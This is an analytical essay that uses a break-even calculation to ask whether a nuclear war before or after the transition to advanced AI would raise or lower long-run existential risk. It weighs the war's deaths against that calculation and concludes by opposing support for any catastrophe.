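This can make nuclear war matter much more than its direct effects suggest. Toby Ord estimates about a 0.1% chance that nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe within a century. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance of a nuclear war after the transition that causes a large setback, and a 10% risk in the second transition. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, five times Ord's figure. MacAskill also suspects that a second attempt would be riskier than the first, because he thinks today's society is on course to handle AI unusually well.

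One objection is that a superintelligence on humanity's side would prevent such wars. MacAskill replies that several rival powers might have superintelligence for decades before anyone made the world safe. Another objection is that survivors might keep some well-behaved AI systems running on leftover hardware, so they wouldn't need a second transition. This is more plausible after a partial collapse than after a total one.

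### Why the timing of the war matters

A war after the transition to advanced AI would expose people to AI risk a second time, because they would have to go through the transition again. If every transition carries a 10% risk and civilisation always recovers from war, the total risk would rise from 10% to 19%. A war before the transition would leave the total at 10%, because people would still go through only one transition, though a different one. MacAskill's figure of 0.5% therefore doesn't apply to a war in the next few years.

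As of late 2026, nobody has built superintelligence. Ord called transformative AI likely a decade away in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026. Even on Cotra's one-year extrapolation, superintelligence is still to come.

The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, because the danger builds up over time. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies existential risks, commented on MacAskill's article that even a ten-year setback could force the world to repeat much of the dangerous period. Such setbacks may also be more likely than hundred-year ones. His point matters most if the war comes after people have already got through much of the danger.

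The 18-month scenario from Gan, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe, suggests how much a war could change the risk. Three quarters of the hazard (the chance of catastrophe per month, added up over time) falls in the last three months. By month 15, people would have got through a 29% risk and would still face a 65% risk. If a war then sent them back to the start with nothing learned, they would face a 75% risk instead. So even a war that late would mostly replace risk they already faced.

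A war over Taiwan would prolong the rest of the transition to advanced AI but wouldn't undo the progress already made, because the models and most of the researchers would survive. Gan distinguishes state hazard, which comes from having a model of a given power in use, from step hazard, which comes from training a stronger one. A chip outage postpones the step hazard but adds months of state hazard, so even a war before the transition can add some exposure.

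### A break-even test

Four numbers are enough for a rough test of a war before the transition:

- r1 is the risk of an AI catastrophe without the war.
- r2 is that risk after the war, if civilisation recovers.
- n is the chance that civilisation never recovers.
- v is the value of a good future after the war, compared with 1 for a good future without it.

Count a catastrophe or a failure to recover as 0. Without the war, the expected value of the long-run future is 1 − r1. With the war, civilisation has to recover, avoid an AI catastrophe and then enjoy a future worth v, so the expected value is (1 − n)(1 − r2)v. The war lowers the long-run loss only if:

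(1 − n)(1 − r2)v > 1 − r1

The next table shows how low r2 would have to be. All of its inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

| AI risk without the war (r1) | Small war: n = 0.1%, v = 0.98 | Larger war: n = 2%, v = 0.95 | Collapse: n = 20%, v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | r2 below 8.1% | below 3.3% | impossible |
| 25% | below 23.4% | below 19.4% | impossible |
| 50% | below 48.9% | below 46.3% | below 21.9% |
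| 75% | below 74.5% | below 73.1% | below 60.9% |

To pass the test in the middle column, the war has to cut an AI risk of 10% by two thirds, but a risk of 50% by only about a fourteenth. If r1 is below 6.9%, the war fails even if it makes AI perfectly safe. The larger war therefore can't pass if r1 is 5%, the lowest median in surveys of AI researchers.

The result is sensitive to v, which is the hardest of the four to estimate. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that people who care about the long-term future shouldn't look only at survival, because many actions can change how good the future is if humanity survives. If v is 0.9 instead of 0.95 in the middle column, a war can't pass at an r1 of 10%, but at an r1 of 50% the limit falls only from 46% to 43%. n should also cover dangers the war sets loose. Shulman points out that an all-out war could release a state's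 hidden biological weapons while disrupting the defences against them.

The delay alone might be enough for a war to pass. In Gan's scenario, a one-year halt with safety research at half speed cuts the risk from 75% to 57%, well below the 73% in the middle column. The total hazard falls by about 39%. The same proportional cut in hazard would take a risk of 50% to 34%, which also passes, and a risk of 10% to about 6%, which fails.

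But that calculation assumes the halt has no effect on the builders. If the race after the war raised the hazard by half, the risk would go back up from 34% to 47%, just above the limit. A rise of that size is easy to imagine. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, doubling the enmity between two builders without changing the lead raised the risk from 40% to 70%, which more than doubles the hazard.

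In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), Cotton-Barratt considers whether a nuclear war might be good by stopping AI. He thinks this is unlikely, because such a war would leave many people alive and most technological progress intact. Like Tomasik, he expects the surviving powers to be more hostile and to rush for powerful AI. In terms of the test, he expects r2 to be higher than r1. He gives no numbers and doesn't discuss how long a chip outage would last, though the length of the outage is the best reason to think that r2 could be lower.

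**What would happen without the war.** r1 has to include the chance that governments slow AI down without a war, as the AI Futures Project wants. People who imagine a war delaying AI often compare it only with a world in which companies carry on at full speed. Gan uses a worked example from the group in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, cutting the risk from 75% to about 40%.

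An even chance of such a policy would lower r1 from 75% to 57.5%. The war would then have to bring the risk below 54%, but a year's outage with safety research at half speed brings it only to 57%. This assumes that the war rules out the policy. If governments might still adopt it afterwards, r2 would be lower too.

A deliberate slowdown could also use the time far better, through policies that a war would not bring about. Gan describes one in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development with a smaller share of its chips. The risk falls to 8% in his scenario, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than he assumes elsewhere.

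### Why people who expect disaster get a different answer

Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy the future anyway expects a war to do less damage to it, so even a small improvement in AI safety can make up for that damage. If r1 is 99%, the safety improvement outweighs the damage from the larger war when r2 is below 98.9%, and even the damage from the collapse when r2 is below 98.4%.

Some people hold views like this. According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligent AI would almost certainly bring doom. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to stop large training runs.

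His position is consistent with the arithmetic, but he argues for enforcing a ban, which is different from a war that only interrupts chip production. If alignment is nearly hopeless, a few more years of research will hardly lower the risk. Suppose a larger war did lower it from 99% to 98%. The expected value of the future would rise from 1% to about 1.9% of the value of a good future without war. But a great many people would have died, and a treaty could have had the same effect without killing them.

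Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, finds a similar pattern in models of existential risk generally. Under a range of assumptions, high estimates of the risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another will probably destroy the world soon afterwards. Pessimism about AI lowers the long-run value of preventing a nuclear war in the same way.

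Nobody knows these risks the way an insurer knows the risk of a house fire. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) distinguishes risk from uncertainty when discussing estimates of AI catastrophe. The difference between 46% and 50% can decide the test, and nobody can estimate r1 or r2 that precisely.

### If alignment is simply hard or simply easy

The models so far treat each transition as having an independent chance of success. A reader of MacAskill's article objected, and MacAskill agreed, that alignment could instead be so easy that any reasonable attempt works or so hard that every attempt fails, without anyone knowing which. If so, a civilisation that had succeeded once would know that the problem was easy and could expect to succeed again, so a later setback would add little AI risk.

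It also weakens the case that a war before the transition could help. If alignment is easy, r1 is close to zero and a war can only do damage. If alignment is impossible and someone builds superintelligence anyway, the future is lost with or without the war. Someone unsure which case is true might put r1 at 50%, but r2 would then also be 50%, which fails the test.

A delay can help only if alignment is neither easy nor hopeless, and success depends on how much people learn before they build. *Senses of Alignment By Default* calls the cases in which our choices have the greatest effect "affectable worlds". Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is easy, a 40% chance that it is hopeless and a 20% chance that it is affectable, in which case success and failure are equally likely. Then r1 is again 50%. To bring r2 below 46.3%, the delay has to cut the risk in the affectable case from 50%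 to about 31%. If the affectable case had less than about a 7% chance of being true, even a delay that solved every affectable problem would fail the test.

There is reason to give the affectable case a good deal more weight than that. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares how hard alignment might be to building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. It argues that the Apollo level is still very possible, and is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level. Extra years can help with a problem like Apollo. However, Apollo also took hundreds of thousands of people and a rich country's budget, and a war could leave safety research with more years but far fewer people and much less money.

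The outcome depends on more than the difficulty of alignment, so a war could also change the risk if alignment is easy or hopeless. Hurried builders can fail at an easy problem. If the problem is hopeless, researchers might use the delay to find this out and persuade governments not to build superintelligence, although governments that had just fought each other would be harder to persuade. A delay also changes who builds AI and what they want from it, which matters because a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI could still create a terrible future.

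### The deaths that the test leaves out

This test counts a death only if it makes recovery less likely or the long-run future worse. According to Rutgers' *Nuclear War Between India and Pakistan Could Kill Millions Worldwide*, a nuclear war between the two countries could kill more than 100 million people immediately, before any famine. If civilisation recovered fully and AI was just as risky afterwards, the test would put the loss at zero. It therefore can't show whether a war is good or bad overall.

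Bostrom's paper shows how much the comparison changes if it counts only people alive now. He assumes that superintelligence could raise their average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. Any delay does harm by this measure, because about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 250 million in four years, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. Bostrom still favours waiting in many cases, usually for less than ten years, because safety work can lower the risk. His earlier work found that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations.

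On Bostrom's measure, a general war does far worse than in the break-even test. If it killed three quarters of the people now alive, it could raise the average life expectancy of everyone now alive only if r1 was above 75%, even if AI afterwards was perfectly safe and arrived without delay. A small war could still raise the average, but the people it killed would gain nothing from safer AI, and nobody would have asked for their consent.

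In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik considered what people should do if a calculation showed that catastrophes would do more good than harm. He wrote that they should still oppose catastrophes when doing so takes little effort or money, and should never support them. So many people care about preventing disasters that working against those people would be unwise as well as uncooperative, and there are ways to improve the future that everyone can support. This reason holds even for someone who cares only about the long run. Following this advice also guards against mistakes, because a conclusion that a nuclear war would help is more likely to come from a wrong number than from a correct one.

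### Choosing between nuclear work and AI work

The test can also compare the long-run value of preventing a war with that of making AI safer. If AI risk is 10% with or without the larger war, the war lowers the expected value of the future from 0.90 to 0.84. Cutting the chance of that war by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as cutting AI risk by about 0.06 points, so a one-point cut in AI risk is about 16 times as valuable as a one-point cut in the chance of war. If the war would double AI risk to 20%, the cut in AI risk is about six times as valuable.

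MacAskill gets a similar ratio for setbacks after the transition. If the risk in each transition (p) and the chance of a setback afterwards (q) are both 10%, and setbacks can repeat, cutting p by one percentage point does ten times as much good as cutting q by the same amount. This is because a setback matters only by causing an extra transition, which carries the risk p again.

These ratios don't measure how much it costs to reduce either risk by a percentage point. A million dollars might lower the chance of war by more or less than it lowers AI risk, and there is no good evidence on either effect. Shulman thinks that AI work offers more for future generations and has favoured giving nuclear work less than 1% of what he would give to AI. He would judge most nuclear projects mainly by how many people they save today. He makes an exception for any unusually effective way to prevent a large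 war, which would do well for both people today and future generations, but he considers such opportunities extremely scarce.

The two kinds of work also overlap. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that rapid AI progress will make nuclear war more likely. Its proposals include clear analysis for the few people who would make the decision, and early commitments to share AI's power as well as its wealth. An agreement of that kind between the United States and China would lower both the chance of war and the pressure to cut corners on safety. Tomasik also favored working directly on AI cooperation over working on catastrophes in general, partly because fewer people were funding AI cooperation at the time.

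People who work on nuclear risk have to choose between preventing war and helping survivors recover. In the test, food reserves, shelters and printed archives can lower n, and archives of safety research might lower r2. Tomasik's argument doesn't support shelters, because they do nothing to prevent the hostility he fears. He also worried that they might make people less careful about avoiding a war. Someone who mainly wants people to survive and rebuild would disagree with him about shelters, but both would want to prevent the war.
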